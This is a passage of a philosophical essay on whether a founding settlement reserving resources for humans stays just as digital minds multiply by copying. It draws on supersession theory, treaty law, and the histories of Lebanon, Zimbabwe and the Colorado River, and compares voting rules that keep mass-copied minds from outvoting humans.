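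This turns the founders' argument against them, because the more responsible they are for Ruth's existence, the more they owe her. But they don't owe her everything, just as parents who give a daughter a good start may keep their house. And by year 23, digital minds and the firms they run would probably be making most of the new minds, so a human who had never created one would have few of a parent's duties. Schwitzgebel and Garza add that people who accept policies harmful to their society's AIs share responsibility for the harm, which would apply to every founder who voted for bad terms.

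### Making the settlement and enforcing it

So far the founders' argument has been about what they did in year 0. Suppose that in year 23 a court orders Ruth to leave a solar farm that the settlement reserves for humans. She has existed for 13 years and will go on existing whatever the court decides. If the law divided everything equally instead, she would have about 11% more. Enforcing the reserve therefore leaves her worse off, so the non-identity problem does not prevent her from complaining about it.

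Boonin accepts this kind of complaint in his own example. He says that if Pebbles could see at birth and Wilma then poked her eyes out, Pebbles would have good reason to resent it and to expect an apology and compensation, although he does not think Wilma wrongs Pebbles by conceiving her blind. Shulman and Bostrom likewise observe that once super-beneficiaries exist, complications about whether we have duties to create people "drop away".

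In the slave child's case, too, the couple sign the contract before he exists, but they hand him over after he is born, and his master then chooses each day to keep him. Someone could therefore accept that signing the contract wronged nobody and still insist that the master free him.

The table applies the distinction to four digital minds, assuming that the non-identity argument is otherwise sound.

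| Digital mind | Can she complain of the founding in year 0? | Can she complain of enforcement in year 23? |
|---|---|---|
| Already running in year 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Created in year 10, and would have existed under any settlement | Yes | Yes |
| Created in year 10 only because of the settlement | No | Yes |
| Created in year 24 only because courts enforced the reserve in year 23 | No | No, but she can complain of enforcement from year 24 onwards |

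The founders cannot consistently answer Ruth by arguing that weak enforcement would discourage people from creating more minds, who would then miss the chance to live. The premises they use to dismiss her complaint also imply that nobody wrongs a mind by never creating her.

Being able to complain does not mean that Ruth is right. A court that makes a burglar return stolen silver also leaves him worse off, with good reason. The court in year 23 needs a reason that justifies making an existing mind poorer, such as the humans' need for food or the plans they have built around the reserve. It does not need to show that the founders had any authority over Ruth.

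Founders could try to avoid these later decisions by making enforcement automatic. Before anyone created a later mind, they might launch the nightwatchman probes described earlier, so that no court had to act in year 23. But anyone who could then switch the probes off would have to justify to Ruth the choice to leave them on. If the probes were intelligent agents, she could complain of what they did. If no agent could change the outcome, the founding would be the only act open to question, and the replies of Woodward and Kumar would matter most.

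### Whether known terms are the only terms owed

The founders may object that enforcement is not really a separate act. They allowed Ruth's creation on the understanding that the law would hold her to the reserve, and would have forbidden it otherwise. On this view, she is entitled only to the terms on which she was created.

Schwitzgebel and Garza reply to a similar argument with a story about a robot that has human-like intelligence and emotions. It costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead, and tells the robot that it should be grateful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the owner to Ana and Vijay, who give their son eight happy years, then painlessly kill him on his ninth birthday so that they can afford a boat. The couple would never have had him if they had known they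 would have to support him until he was 18, but that plainly does not excuse them. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that although the boy in some sense owes his parents his existence, this does not entitle them to end his life.

The founders want to keep something for humans, which is much less shocking than killing a child. A couple may decide to have a child only if they can keep their house, and the child cannot demand half of it when she grows up. She has no claim because the house is theirs, not because she owes her existence to their decision. The neighbours' daughter cannot demand half of it either, although she would have existed whatever the couple decided.

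This suggests testing each term of the settlement by asking whether the founders could rightly impose it on a mind who would have existed anyway. If a term fails this test, the fact that Ruth owes the founders her existence does not justify it. A guarantee that humans will have enough to live on passes easily. A claim to a tenth of all galaxies passes only if humans already had some right to those galaxies, and creating Ruth does not give them one.

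It also matters who knew the terms. Someone who buys land with a public footpath across it can read the deeds first, then offer less or buy elsewhere, so she has little cause to complain about walkers. The founders knew the terms of Ruth's creation, but Ruth could not have known or refused them.

One part of the founders' reply still holds. Humans could have banned digital minds. They took a risk when they relied on the law's promise of security and allowed them instead. If digital minds then abolished the guarantee, humans might end up poorer than if they had kept the ban. That would be unfair to them even though no later mind had promised anything. This unfairness supports a rule that humans must not lose by having let digital minds exist. If the rule protected what humans have today, it would take almost nothing from later minds, because humans today use a minute fraction of the Sun's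 output. The founders might answer that without digital minds they would eventually have settled the galaxies themselves, and should be compensated for losing them. But they had never held those resources, and might never have reached them without the help of digital minds.

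## Whether a share that was fair when fixed can become unfair

Suppose the founders were entitled to reserve a tenth of all resources for humans in year 0. Humans might still not be entitled to all of that share in year 23, because what people may keep can depend on how others are faring. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends a version of this idea in "Superseding Historic Injustice", a 1992 essay about land that European settlers took from Māori and other Indigenous peoples. He uses the term "supersession" for the way a just holding can become unjust, or an unjust one just, when circumstances change enough.

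### Waldron's waterholes

Waldron imagines several groups living on a savanna, each with its own waterhole. While everyone has enough water, a group does nothing wrong by telling outsiders to use their own. Then an ecological disaster dries up every waterhole except one. Waldron thinks the group that owns it can no longer rightly turn the others away, even though it acquired the waterhole fairly. The group may even have to drink less and work out a ration that meets everybody's needs.

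In another version, a greedy group unjustly forces its way into a neighbour's waterhole while its own is still full. If every other waterhole then dries up, the intruders become entitled to share the one they invaded. Christie's *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals* quotes Waldron's caution that supersession is possible but does not always happen. Whether it does depends on which circumstances matter morally and how they have changed.

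The disaster weakens the founders' case in the original story, since a fair title in year 0 would not settle what humans may keep later. The story of the intruders helps humans. Even if the founders had no right to impose the reserve, justice might require digital minds to leave humans part of it if, by year 23, humans had lost their jobs and had nothing else to live on. Harrison (2021) argues in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* that new circumstances may defeat a claim to get something back but not a claim to reparation for the wrong. Digital minds might therefore have to let humans keep a share and still be owed an apology or some compensation for the founders' wrong.

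### From year 13 to year 23

In year 13 each digital mind still has far more than a human, so humans are hardly hoarding a vital resource. When the reserve becomes unfair depends on the measure of fairness. If fairness means equal resources per head, humans have more than their fair share from year 16. If it means resources in proportion to need, they do from year 23 if a human needs 120 times as much as a digital mind, and from year 26 if a human needs 1,000 times as much.

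All three dates concern inequality, whereas Waldron's neighbours are dying of thirst. To see when digital minds would be in that position, suppose the stock is all the power humanity uses today, about 20 trillion watts. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and a digital mind needing a 120th of that would run on 0.83 watts. In year 23 each human has 250 watts and each digital mind has about two, so everybody can live. By year 25 each digital mind has just over half a watt, which is too little to run all of them at once.

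A ration can solve the problem in Waldron's waterhole case because the disaster removes water once and leaves the number of drinkers unchanged. The case now seems to apply to humans, who might have to accept a ration, but here the number of digital minds keeps growing. If humans cut themselves to a bare 100 watts each, digital minds would still have less than 0.6 watts each. Taking away the whole reserve would kill every human and raise each digital mind's portion by a ninth, and a population that doubles every year would use up that gain in 55 days.

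A bigger stock helps less than one might expect. The Sun puts out about 19 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, yet with yearly doubling the same shortage would arrive only 44 years later, around year 68. (Digital minds might stop multiplying long before that, because nobody would pay to start a mind that could not run.)

Philosophers who accept supersession disagree about how far it goes. Some apply it only where people would otherwise fall below the minimum that justice requires. Others distinguish full supersession from a partial kind, in which the owners lose only what others need. The waterhole example supports only these limited views, because its owners keep a ration and their neighbours' lives are at stake. A digital mind living comfortably in year 23 on a 117th of a human's resources would need another argument for a larger share, such as a principle of equality. If she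 were short of power, she would have a strong claim to any power humans did not need, but not to the power that keeps them alive.

### Relying on a change of one's own making

Nobody in Waldron's story causes the drought. Suppose instead that a group lets its own waterhole silt up through neglect, or invites 10,000 cousins to live beside it, and then asks for half of its neighbours' water. Letting anyone die of thirst would be cruel, but the neighbours could reasonably say that half is too much and that the group should bear most of the shortage it caused.

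Waldron considers the related worry that his thesis gives people a reason to seize land and hold it until their possession becomes rightful. He replies that only a change in circumstances, not the passage of time, can make it rightful. This reply is less reassuring when the people who gain can change the circumstances themselves. Waldron's *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* applies the thesis to the Palestinian right of return and to Israeli settlements in the Occupied Territories. The settlements are a hard case because a state that moves its citizens onto land changes the circumstances it might later cite.

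Article 62 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) allows a state to withdraw from a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state may not use this rule to leave a treaty that establishes a boundary, or rely on a change that resulted from its own breach of the treaty or of any other international obligation it owed to another party.

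The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes the rule as well established but available only in exceptional circumstances. Courts have applied it strictly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use it to abandon a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams along the Danube. Communism had since collapsed in both countries and the project no longer looked profitable, but the court did not consider these changes enough.

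Strictly speaking, a digital mind created after the settlement cannot invoke Article 62, because she never consented to the settlement and so has nothing to withdraw from. The rule still shows which excuses states will accept from one another, and its conditions fit the human reserve surprisingly well.

The founders reserve a share for humans because they expect digital minds to multiply. They wrote the rule to withstand that growth, so the growth can hardly count as an unforeseen reason for dropping it. A digital mind could reply that the founders expected billions of digital minds and got trillions. But the founders knew the population would keep doubling, which weakens this reply, because they could have worked out when it would reach trillions.

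The exception for boundaries would also help the founders, but only if they reserved particular places. States treat borders as permanent, even when the population on one side doubles, because reopening them tends to start wars. A list of named galaxies would resemble a border, but a tenth of everything produced each year would be more like a continuing debt, which Article 62 does cover. Even borders can depend on things that move. Árnadóttir's *Termination of Maritime Boundaries Due to a Fundamental Change of Circumstances* discusses boundaries at sea, which states draw from coasts that can shift.

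Article 62 prevents a party from relying on a change it caused itself only if the change resulted from its own breach, which is a narrower exclusion than the founders would like. A country whose population doubles through births has breached nothing. If the settlement allowed digital minds to copy themselves freely, the exclusion would not cover their growth either. Founders who want to hold digital minds responsible for their own crowding should therefore put a limit on copying into the settlement. Minds that exceeded the limit could not then use the resulting growth to argue for a larger share.

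### Whether a copy answers for its maker's choice

Only some digital minds chose to multiply. If firms with human shareholders create most of the new minds, humans are responsible for much of the crowding and have made money from it, so they can hardly blame those minds for it.

Minds that copy themselves are different. By year 23, a copy of one of the original million could remember deciding to copy herself 23 times. There is reason to think that copies inherit their originals' promises, and if they do, it seems odd to say that they inherit none of the responsibility for the copying. If a mind makes a thousand copies in order to collect a thousand portions, each copy remembers the plan and stands to gain from it, so none of them can claim to be innocent. But a copy who remembers only that her employer told her to copy herself is much less responsible, and a newly designed AI has no earlier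 self who decided anything.

Human families give a reason to separate what someone needs from how large a share she may demand. A seventh child whose parents could barely afford six has as much right to food as any other child. But the size of her family does not entitle her to part of the neighbours' garden, and if her parents leave a house, the seven children must divide it. Similarly, a copy's claim to enough power to run on does not depend on who decided to make her, but once she has enough, her claim to part of the human reserve could well depend on that.

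Parties behind the veil of ignorance might want a fixed portion for each family of copies, which would rightly make the family that copies itself bear the loss. A mind who doubled her family every year for ten years would have 1,024 versions sharing what she once had alone, and nobody else would lose anything. The running example has no such rule, so the minds who suffer most unfairly are those who never copied themselves. Between year 16 and year 23, such a mind's portion shrinks to a 128th of what it was. If the law then abolished the human reserve and gave all of it to digital minds, her portion would recover only to about a 115th of its year 16 size. She has a serious complaint, but nearly all of it is against other digital minds and the firms that made them.

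### Lebanon's six seats to five

Lebanese politicians fixed a ratio of parliamentary seats between Christians and Muslims and kept it while the two communities' numbers changed. The ratio was part of the National Pact, an unwritten understanding reached in 1943, as the country was winning independence from France. The pact was between Bishara al-Khoury, a Maronite Christian who became president, and Riad al-Solh, a Sunni Muslim who became prime minister. Later presidents were to be Maronites and later prime ministers Sunnis. Christians would have six seats for every five that went to Muslims, which in 1943 meant 30 and 25. A 1932 census had found a slim Christian majority, so 54.5% of the seats was not far from the Christians' share of the population.

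Over the next three decades Muslims had larger families than Christians and were less likely to emigrate. By the 1970s most observers believed that Muslims were the majority. Nobody could prove it, because no Lebanese government has held a census since 1932, and the people who stood to lose seats had good reason to avoid one.

Lebanon's civil war began in 1975, lasted 15 years and killed about 150,000 people in a country of about three million. The 6:5 ratio of Christian to Muslim seats in parliament was only one of its causes, and Palestinian armed groups and the interventions of Syria and Israel probably mattered at least as much. In October 1989 the surviving members of a parliament elected in 1972 met in Taif, Saudi Arabia, and agreed to give Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats. They enlarged parliament from 99 members to 108, keeping the Christians' 54 seats and raising the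 Muslims' from 45 to 54. They also moved much of the Maronite president's power to a cabinet divided equally between Christians and Muslims.

The Taif agreement cut the Christian share of seats by 4.5 percentage points, to half. The new ratio did not match the population either. Muslims may now be about two-thirds of Lebanese citizens, in which case a Christian has roughly twice a Muslim's representation. The deputies at Taif intended equal numbers as a step towards abolishing religious shares, but no parliament has abolished them.

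Lebanon shows the danger of fixing a share without an agreed way to revise it. The group that benefits can block evidence that conditions have changed, and the other side may conclude that only force will work. Founders could take some comfort that the equal representation adopted afterwards has lasted for more than 30 years, even though the communities are not equal in size. Perhaps each community values the assurance that the other cannot outvote it. That would be an argument for giving humans a veto over certain decisions, but it wouldn't show that they should own a tenth of the universe.

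Lebanon's case also differs because the deputies at Taif could add nine seats for Muslims without taking any from Christians, whereas nobody can add to a fixed stock of resources. Muslims were already almost half of the population when a Muslim leader helped make the original bargain, but digital minds created later would not yet exist when the human share was fixed.

Above all, the Lebanese could not multiply at will. Muslims went from about half of the population to perhaps two-thirds over most of a century, while in the running example the digital minds' share grows by as much between year 13 and year 14. Granting citizenship was the nearest equivalent to copying. A decree in 1994 naturalised well over 100,000 people, most of them Muslim, and Christian leaders fought it. The amended constitution also rules out permanently settling foreigners in Lebanon, a clause that politicians chiefly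 apply to Palestinian refugees. Citizenship became this contentious over a change of a few per cent, so it would be far more contentious if a group could add a billion members in an afternoon.

### Zimbabwe's twenty white seats

Zimbabwe's founders reserved a share of parliamentary seats for a small minority and set a date after which the majority could end it. In late 1979, the British government held talks at Lancaster House in London between the guerrilla leaders Robert Mugabe and Joshua Nkomo and the government of Bishop Abel Muzorewa, in which whites still had great influence. They agreed on a House of Assembly with 100 seats, 20 of them elected by voters on a separate roll for whites and people of Asian and mixed descent. Whites were about 3% of the population, so they got roughly eight times as many members per head as black voters. This was still a concession by whites, because a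 constitution from earlier that year had given them 28 seats.

For seven years, only a unanimous vote of the House could abolish the 20 seats reserved for whites. After that, 70 votes were enough, so the 80 members elected on the other roll could do it alone. More than half of the whites emigrated in those seven years, so those who stayed became even more over-represented, through no act of the majority. In 1985 they gave 15 of their 20 seats to the party of Ian Smith, the former leader of white-ruled Rhodesia, which infuriated Mugabe. Parliament abolished the seats in 1987, soon after the seven years ended. The remaining members filled the vacancies themselves and chose several whites.

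Almost nobody fought to keep the seats, and nobody died because of the change. But it removed a bloc of opposition members from parliament in the same year that Mugabe's party created a powerful executive presidency, so it also harmed black Zimbabweans who opposed him.

Zimbabwe's Lancaster House constitution required the government to pay promptly and in full for any farm it took, and made that protection almost impossible to amend for ten years. Parliament weakened it after 1990. From 2000, the government seized most of the country's 4,500 or so large white-owned farms, often violently, and farm output collapsed. In 2020 the government agreed to pay the former owners $3.5 billion for buildings, dams and other improvements, but nothing for the land. Madison made much the same distinction between land and improvements when he said that the living have a title to the earth only in its natural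 state.

The reserved seats support the idea that a majority will tolerate a generous share for a minority if the majority knows when it can end the arrangement. They were also a poor guarantee of security, since whites lost their farms years after losing the seats and might well have lost the farms even if they had kept the seats. A human in year 23 would be in a similar position. She needs permanent protection for her food and home, which a tenth of all galaxies for a limited period would not provide.

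The parallel with Zimbabwe has two weaknesses. Whites who disliked their prospects could move to South Africa or Britain, and most did, but humans would have nowhere to go beyond the reach of digital minds. Black Zimbabweans also had a claim to reparation, because whites had acquired much of the land through conquest and through laws that kept black farmers off it. Digital minds would have no such claim to galaxies that nobody had taken from them.

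The majority also had representatives at the London talks, and everyone there knew roughly how large it would be when the seven years ended. Zimbabwe's population grew by about a quarter in that time. Digital minds that doubled every year would multiply 128-fold over the same period, so a term that seemed short in 1979 would be long enough for a tiny minority to become a majority.

### The Colorado River

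The founders' reasons for reserving a share most closely resemble those of the states upstream on the Colorado River a century ago. As High Country News explains, whoever first used the river's water could keep using it, and California was growing much faster than its neighbours. Colorado, Utah, Wyoming and New Mexico feared that by the time they needed water, Californians would already own the right to it, so they wanted a share that California could not take by growing faster.

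Commissioners from seven states, chaired by Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, agreed on the Colorado River Compact in November 1922. The compact, reproduced in the Arizona Legislature's *45-1311. Ratification*, gave the Upper Basin and the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada) 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year each, "in perpetuity". An acre-foot supplies two to four houses for a year. The upstream states also promised not to reduce the flow to the Lower Basin below 75 million acre-feet in any ten-year period. The seven states can end the compact only by unanimous agreement, and even then every right established under it would continue.

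The commissioners had promised more water than the river carried. They assumed a flow of 16.4 million acre-feet a year where the basins meet, a figure that made it easier to reach a deal. According to Eos' *Fixing the Flawed Colorado River Compact*, the government hydrologist Eugene La Rue had calculated 15 million and wrote to warn Hoover, but received only a thank-you note. In 1944 the United States promised Mexico another 1.5 million, which brought the total to 16.5 million. Inside Climate News' *Fearing ‘Catastrophic Impacts’ From Water Cuts, Nevada Sues Feds* puts the river's natural flow at a historical average of 14.7 million, but at only 11.2 million between 2020 and 2024, after two decades of drought worsened by climate change. The total promised is nearly 50 percent more than that recent flow.

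The states disagree about who should bear the loss. The table shows how much of 11.2 million acre-feet each basin would get, before either supplies Mexico.

| Millions of acre-feet a year | Upper Basin | Lower Basin |
|---|---|---|
| What the commissioners promised in 1922 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| If the Upper Basin must always send 7.5 downstream | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| If the basins must share the river equally | 5.6 | 5.6 |

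Percentages would have avoided part of this trouble. When the upstream states divided their own water in 1948, they gave Colorado 51.75%, Utah 23%, Wyoming 14% and New Mexico 11.25%, so that a dry year would reduce every state's amount in proportion. But Kuhn and Fleck (2023), in *The Upper Colorado River Basin Compact at 75*, point out that the states no longer agree on what total the percentages apply to. The 1948 negotiators meant the water left after their deliveries downstream. Upstream leaders now argue that the 1922 compact was meant to divide the river's water equally, and that their deliveries should shrink with the river.

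A human reserve of 10% is also set as a percentage, so it would adjust if the founders had misjudged the stock. It could still lead to the same dispute. If digital minds built their own probes and reached galaxies that no human technology could have reached, humans would say a tenth of those galaxies belonged to the reserve, but digital minds would say the reserve covered only what was within reach in year 0.

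The peaceful attempt to reopen the arrangements continues. The operating rules for the river's two great reservoirs were due to expire in 2026, and the states could not agree on new ones. The Arizona Department of Water Resources blames the upstream states for refusing to accept specific cuts, while Wyoming's chief negotiator told Inside Climate News that his state already goes without water in every drought. The federal government intervened on 21 August. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) sets out Lower Basin cuts of 1.25 million acre-feet a year, with 760,000 from Arizona, 440,000 from California and 50,000 from Nevada. *Federal officials announce water cuts as Colorado River supplies continue to plunge* (Pineda and Yu, 2026) reports that Mexico will take 250,000 less. Under the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future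 Colorado River Operations* (2026), officials will normally write new rules every two years until 2036, or longer-lasting ones if the states can agree on them.

The upstream states face no compulsory cuts. According to The Nevada Independent, this is because the government can reduce the fixed amounts of water that the Lower Basin states receive by contract from a federal reservoir when there is a shortage, and the upstream states have no such contracts. Nevada sued three days after the announcement. It claims that the ten-year plan would let the government take 213,556 acre-feet a year from the state, about 71% of its allocation (Eos, 2026).

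Casanova (2026) reports in *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan* that Arizona asked in October to join the case. Its legislature has built up a $9 million fund for legal work on the river, according to KUER. In November, *Conservation Programs in the Colorado River’s Upper Basin Inch Forward* (Bolster, 2026) found that voluntary water saving upstream was on track, but that there was no agreement on who should get credit for the saved water. *Lawsuit challenges new Colorado River rules* (Heath, 2026) reported another suit on 3 December, over threatened fish in the Grand Canyon.

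So far the harm has been expense, litigation and dry fields, far less than Lebanon suffered. This is probably mainly because the states have courts and a federal government above them, the kind of "umpire" that Jefferson thought successive generations lacked. Humans and digital minds might have no such umpire, or one that digital minds controlled.

The 1922 compact also shows what can happen to people left out of the negotiations. The river basin's Native American tribes had no representatives at the talks, although the Supreme Court had recognised tribal water rights in 1908. The negotiators of 1948 left each state to meet the tribes' needs out of its own portion, and Kuhn and Fleck describe how upstream leaders later used federal legislation to keep tribes from using all the water they were entitled to. A 2018 study found that 29 tribes hold enforceable rights to as much as 2.8 million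 acre-feet a year, more than a fifth of the river's average flow in recent decades. Tribal claims have kept the division unsettled. The commissioners could have invited the tribes in 1922, however, while people fixing a share today cannot invite digital minds that do not exist yet.

Nevada is the closest example of a population that grew by choice. Congress fixed its share of Colorado River water at 300,000 acre-feet a year in 1928, when fewer than 100,000 people lived in the state. More than three million live there now, but the share did not increase as people moved to Las Vegas. In its lawsuit, Nevada asks the upstream states to share the shortage, but it doesn't claim a larger portion on the grounds that its population has grown. Founders could fairly cite this as a precedent for expecting a group that grows to live within its share.

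But Nevada took nearly a century to grow about 35-fold, which gave Las Vegas time to recycle its water and tear up its lawns. Digital minds doubling every year would grow as much in just over five years. And no one in Nevada could have created a million new residents overnight to claim water for them. The two-year rules that federal officials adopted in August work only if the number of people who need the river stays about the same until the next revision. In the running example, the number of digital minds would have quadrupled by then.

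## Who could reopen the settlement, and by what procedure

Nevada could sue over the Colorado River because American law already recognises it as a party and because a state can't be copied. A digital mind who wanted to reopen the human reserve might not be recognised as a party, and there might be a trillion copies of her before any vote was held.

A digital mind created later might have what lawyers call standing to complain to a court, to vote on changing the settlement's terms, or to withdraw from them. A mind could have any one of these rights without the others.

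### What would qualify a digital mind

Standing to complain should be the easiest to get. A mind needs only interests that the settlement could damage, and a guardian can argue her case if she can't, as guardians do for infants. Companies already have the private-law rights that Salib and Goldstein would give AIs, so the change would extend existing law more than replace it. Some politicians want to rule this out in advance. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) report in *Artificial Persons* that a dozen American states have considered bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood.

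A complaint can achieve only what the court has power to order. An ordinary court can make a landlord pay if he cheats a digital mind of her portion of the 90%. But if she objects to the 10% reserved for humans, and that reserve is part of the constitution, the judge may agree with her and still have to enforce it. The founders could give complaints more force by letting a court send a disputed term back to the voters.

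Akova (2023), in *Artificially sentient beings*, considers two principles from democratic theory for deciding who may vote. Under the all-affected principle, anyone whom a decision affects has a right to take part in making it. Under the all-subjected principle, that right belongs to anyone who must obey the decision. The two can give different answers for digital minds in a self-sufficient virtual world, whose affairs might never affect anyone outside it. But such a world needs electricity, and Akova notes that a decision about how much to supply could be a matter of life and death for the minds inside and could affect energy prices outside. The human reserve likewise affects all later digital minds, because it limits the resources they can have. They must also obey the rule to leave it alone, so they qualify to vote under either principle.

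The founders could not have satisfied either principle on the day of the settlement, because the digital minds created later did not yet exist and could not vote. A later vote on whether to keep the reserve would be those minds' first opportunity to do so.

Being affected by the reserve cannot be enough to qualify someone to reopen the settlement, since babies and dogs would be affected too. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add a test from Rawls, who counted anyone as a full member of society if they had a capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good (roughly, an idea of what is worth pursuing in life). They argue that an AI could have both capacities without feeling anything, although they think no present system has them. These capacities become apparent over time. A language model that ran for a few minutes might be sentient, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it is much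 less clear that it could be a person. If firms start and stop minds by the million, many of those running on the day of a vote may not have run for long enough to form an opinion.

Humans do not have to prove that they are conscious before they vote, and most would find the demand insulting. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think an AI whose conduct showed both capacities should have the same presumption of equality, without having to prove that it is conscious.

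A formal right to vote might still be worth little to a digital mind that has been kept from forming political views. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI, Emma, whose mind is much like an ordinary adult's but who may not vote, own property or sign contracts. Her makers also stop her from developing political views, because they want a product that will not anger any of its users.

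Emma's case is not the only reason for reform. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* argues that a government is illegitimate if it upholds the rights of only a small percentage of the people it governs, and that a state could quickly reach that point by letting a company mass-produce digital minds on its territory. In year 23 of the running example, a government that upheld only humans' rights would be upholding the rights of about one mind in 1,050. But upholding a mind's rights need not mean giving her an equal vote on everything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take over, gradually or suddenly, by giving them more legitimate power. The right to vote is the most obvious example.

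*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also raises the possibility of a right to leave certain conditions permanently. Anyone with a saved copy of a digital person can restart them, so this right would require a ban on reloading copies that had objected. To qualify, a mind would need a settled wish to leave, and perhaps no unpaid debts.

Groups might also withdraw from the settlement. Akova compares a virtual world to a city that a government builds in the desert, where people move in over the years but nobody ever holds an election. He suggests that giving residents control of the virtual world's code would free them from unnecessary interference. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open whether humans and artificial persons would share one constitution or deal with each other as two peoples, and whether a human could opt in to the artificial persons' constitution.

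Self-government would give digital minds control of their own 90% but no more access to the 10% reserved for humans than they had before. They might ask to withdraw, with each departing mind taking an equal share of all the resources. That would reward copying, since a mind who made a million copies of itself just before leaving would gain a million extra shares.

### How quickly copies pass a threshold

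If one mind shows that a term of the settlement is unjust, a billion copies repeating her argument do not make her complaint stronger, but they would decide the result if the question were put to a vote.

To hold a fraction *q* of all votes, digital minds need *q*/(1 − *q*) minds for every human. With 8 billion humans and a million digital minds that double every year, this works out as follows:

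| Votes needed | Digital minds per human | When digital minds have enough |
|---|---|---|
| One-half | 1 | About 13 years |
| Two-thirds | 2 | About 14 years |
| Three-quarters | 3 | About 14.5 years |
| 99% | 99 | About 19.6 years |

Raising the requirement from half to 99% therefore protects humans for less than seven more years, or for only hours if someone can start enough copies of a digital mind in an afternoon. Requiring unanimity would protect them indefinitely, but it would also let a single human keep the reserve in place forever. Some constitutions avoid this problem by counting units that are harder to create than voters. An amendment to the American constitution, for example, needs approval from three-quarters of the states, and a new state cannot join without the consent of Congress.

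Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in online voting, where one person can open many accounts to create fake voters, called sybils. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes work by Shahaf and colleagues on how large a majority a change should need when some voters are fake. Suppose 20 of 100 voters are fake. A proposal that only half of the 80 genuine voters support can get at most 60 votes, 40 from them and 20 from the fake voters, so requiring more than 60 keeps the fake voters from passing it. The genuine voters can still pass a proposal they all support, with 80 votes. Once a third of the voters are fake, the rule has to require more than two-thirds of the votes, which is more than the genuine voters have. If humans treated all digital minds as sybils, this rule would stop working in about year 12.

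There would be no good reason to treat copied minds as sybils, or fake accounts, because a copied mind is somebody who has to live with the result and a fake account is not. But copied minds are like sybils in that another person may have made them in order to win.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) reports a more drastic result by Fioravanti and Massó. In their model, voters with a restricted range of preferences choose which of several items to adopt. If voters must never benefit from casting duplicate or untruthful votes, and any set of items must be able to win, then each item must require either a single vote or everybody's. The theorem does not cover constitutions, but it suggests using different rules for reviewing the settlement and for changing it. It would be reckless to let one mind change the settlement, but not to let one mind with a serious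 complaint start a review. Copying that mind would gain nothing, because one request would already be enough.

### Four ways to keep copies from deciding

A settlement could require separate majorities, so that a change passed only if most humans and most digital minds voted for it. Humans could then never lose the reserve by being outnumbered. But in year 23, 4 billion humans could block something that 8.4 trillion digital minds wanted, and one human's vote would weigh as much as about 1,050 digital votes. The United States Senate has a milder imbalance. California has nearly 70 times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of senators, and under the Constitution no state can lose its equal vote without its consent. Americans have accepted this for a long time, but a Californian who objects can move to Wyoming, while a digital mind could not become human.

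Separate majorities also don't prevent anyone from gaining control of a group's vote by making copies. The largest family of copies would control the digital majority. If emulations voted as humans, one rich person with 9 billion emulations of herself would control the human majority too.

Another rule would have each mind and all its copies share one vote. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) tests this rule on a being that is one person on Monday, divides into a thousand on Tuesday and recombines on Wednesday. If every copy has a full vote, the being can divide just before an election and choose the winner. If the copies share one vote, those who want to go on living separately are underrepresented and can recover their influence only by merging, which for them might be like a death sentence.

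In the running example, sharing votes leaves digital minds with almost no voting power. If they all descend from the original million through copying, they share a million votes against humans' 8 billion, or about 0.01% of the total, and each has one 8.4-millionth of a vote. Firms could evade the rule by designing slightly different minds instead of copying old ones, so officials would have to decide how different a mind must be to found a new family. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons make up a system that can copy itself and merge at will.

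Copies might instead get their own votes after living apart for 18 years, just as children get theirs at 18. This rule is less fair than it seems, because in a population that doubles every year, only one mind in 262,144 is old enough to vote at any given time. The digital electorate would be 32 million in year 23 and would not match the human electorate in size until year 31. The 18 years would also have to be calendar years, because a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would experience 18 years in under a week.

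Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of copies that someone has mass-produced illegally, to weaken the incentive to make them. They also propose a Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, under which two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status however they came into existence. They think the two are compatible because equal status does not always require equal treatment. The limit is still hard on the copies, who broke no law. Many countries once denied children inheritance rights because their parents were unmarried, and most have stopped. It would be fairer to start by taking away the vote and hardware of the person who made the copies.

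Such limits do little harm if they deter people from creating too many minds. Suppose the law lets a digital population of one million grow by 10% a year and denies a vote to any mind created beyond that limit. If everyone complies, every digital mind can vote. If the population instead doubles every year, about 9 million minds have a vote in year 23 and the other 8.4 trillion have none. The founders could also set the quota so that lawful digital voters never outnumbered humans.

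| Rule, in year 23 | What humans have | What it costs in equality |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 0.1% of the votes | Nothing formally, but whoever makes the most copies wins |
| Separate majorities | A veto | One human vote weighs as much as about 1,050 digital votes |
| One vote for each family of copies | 99.99% of the votes | A copy has one 8.4-millionth of a vote |
| A copy votes after 18 calendar years | 99.6% of the votes | One digital mind in 262,144 can vote |
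| No vote for minds above a 10% growth quota | 99.9% of the votes | About one digital mind in 940,000 can vote |

Separate majorities look like the best of these options, because they protect humans without giving them control over everything else. The inequality is also easier to justify if the veto covers only a few subjects. Digital minds would lose very little from a human veto over cutting off human food and power, but a veto over a tenth of all galaxies would deprive them of those galaxies.

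### Tying oneself to the mast

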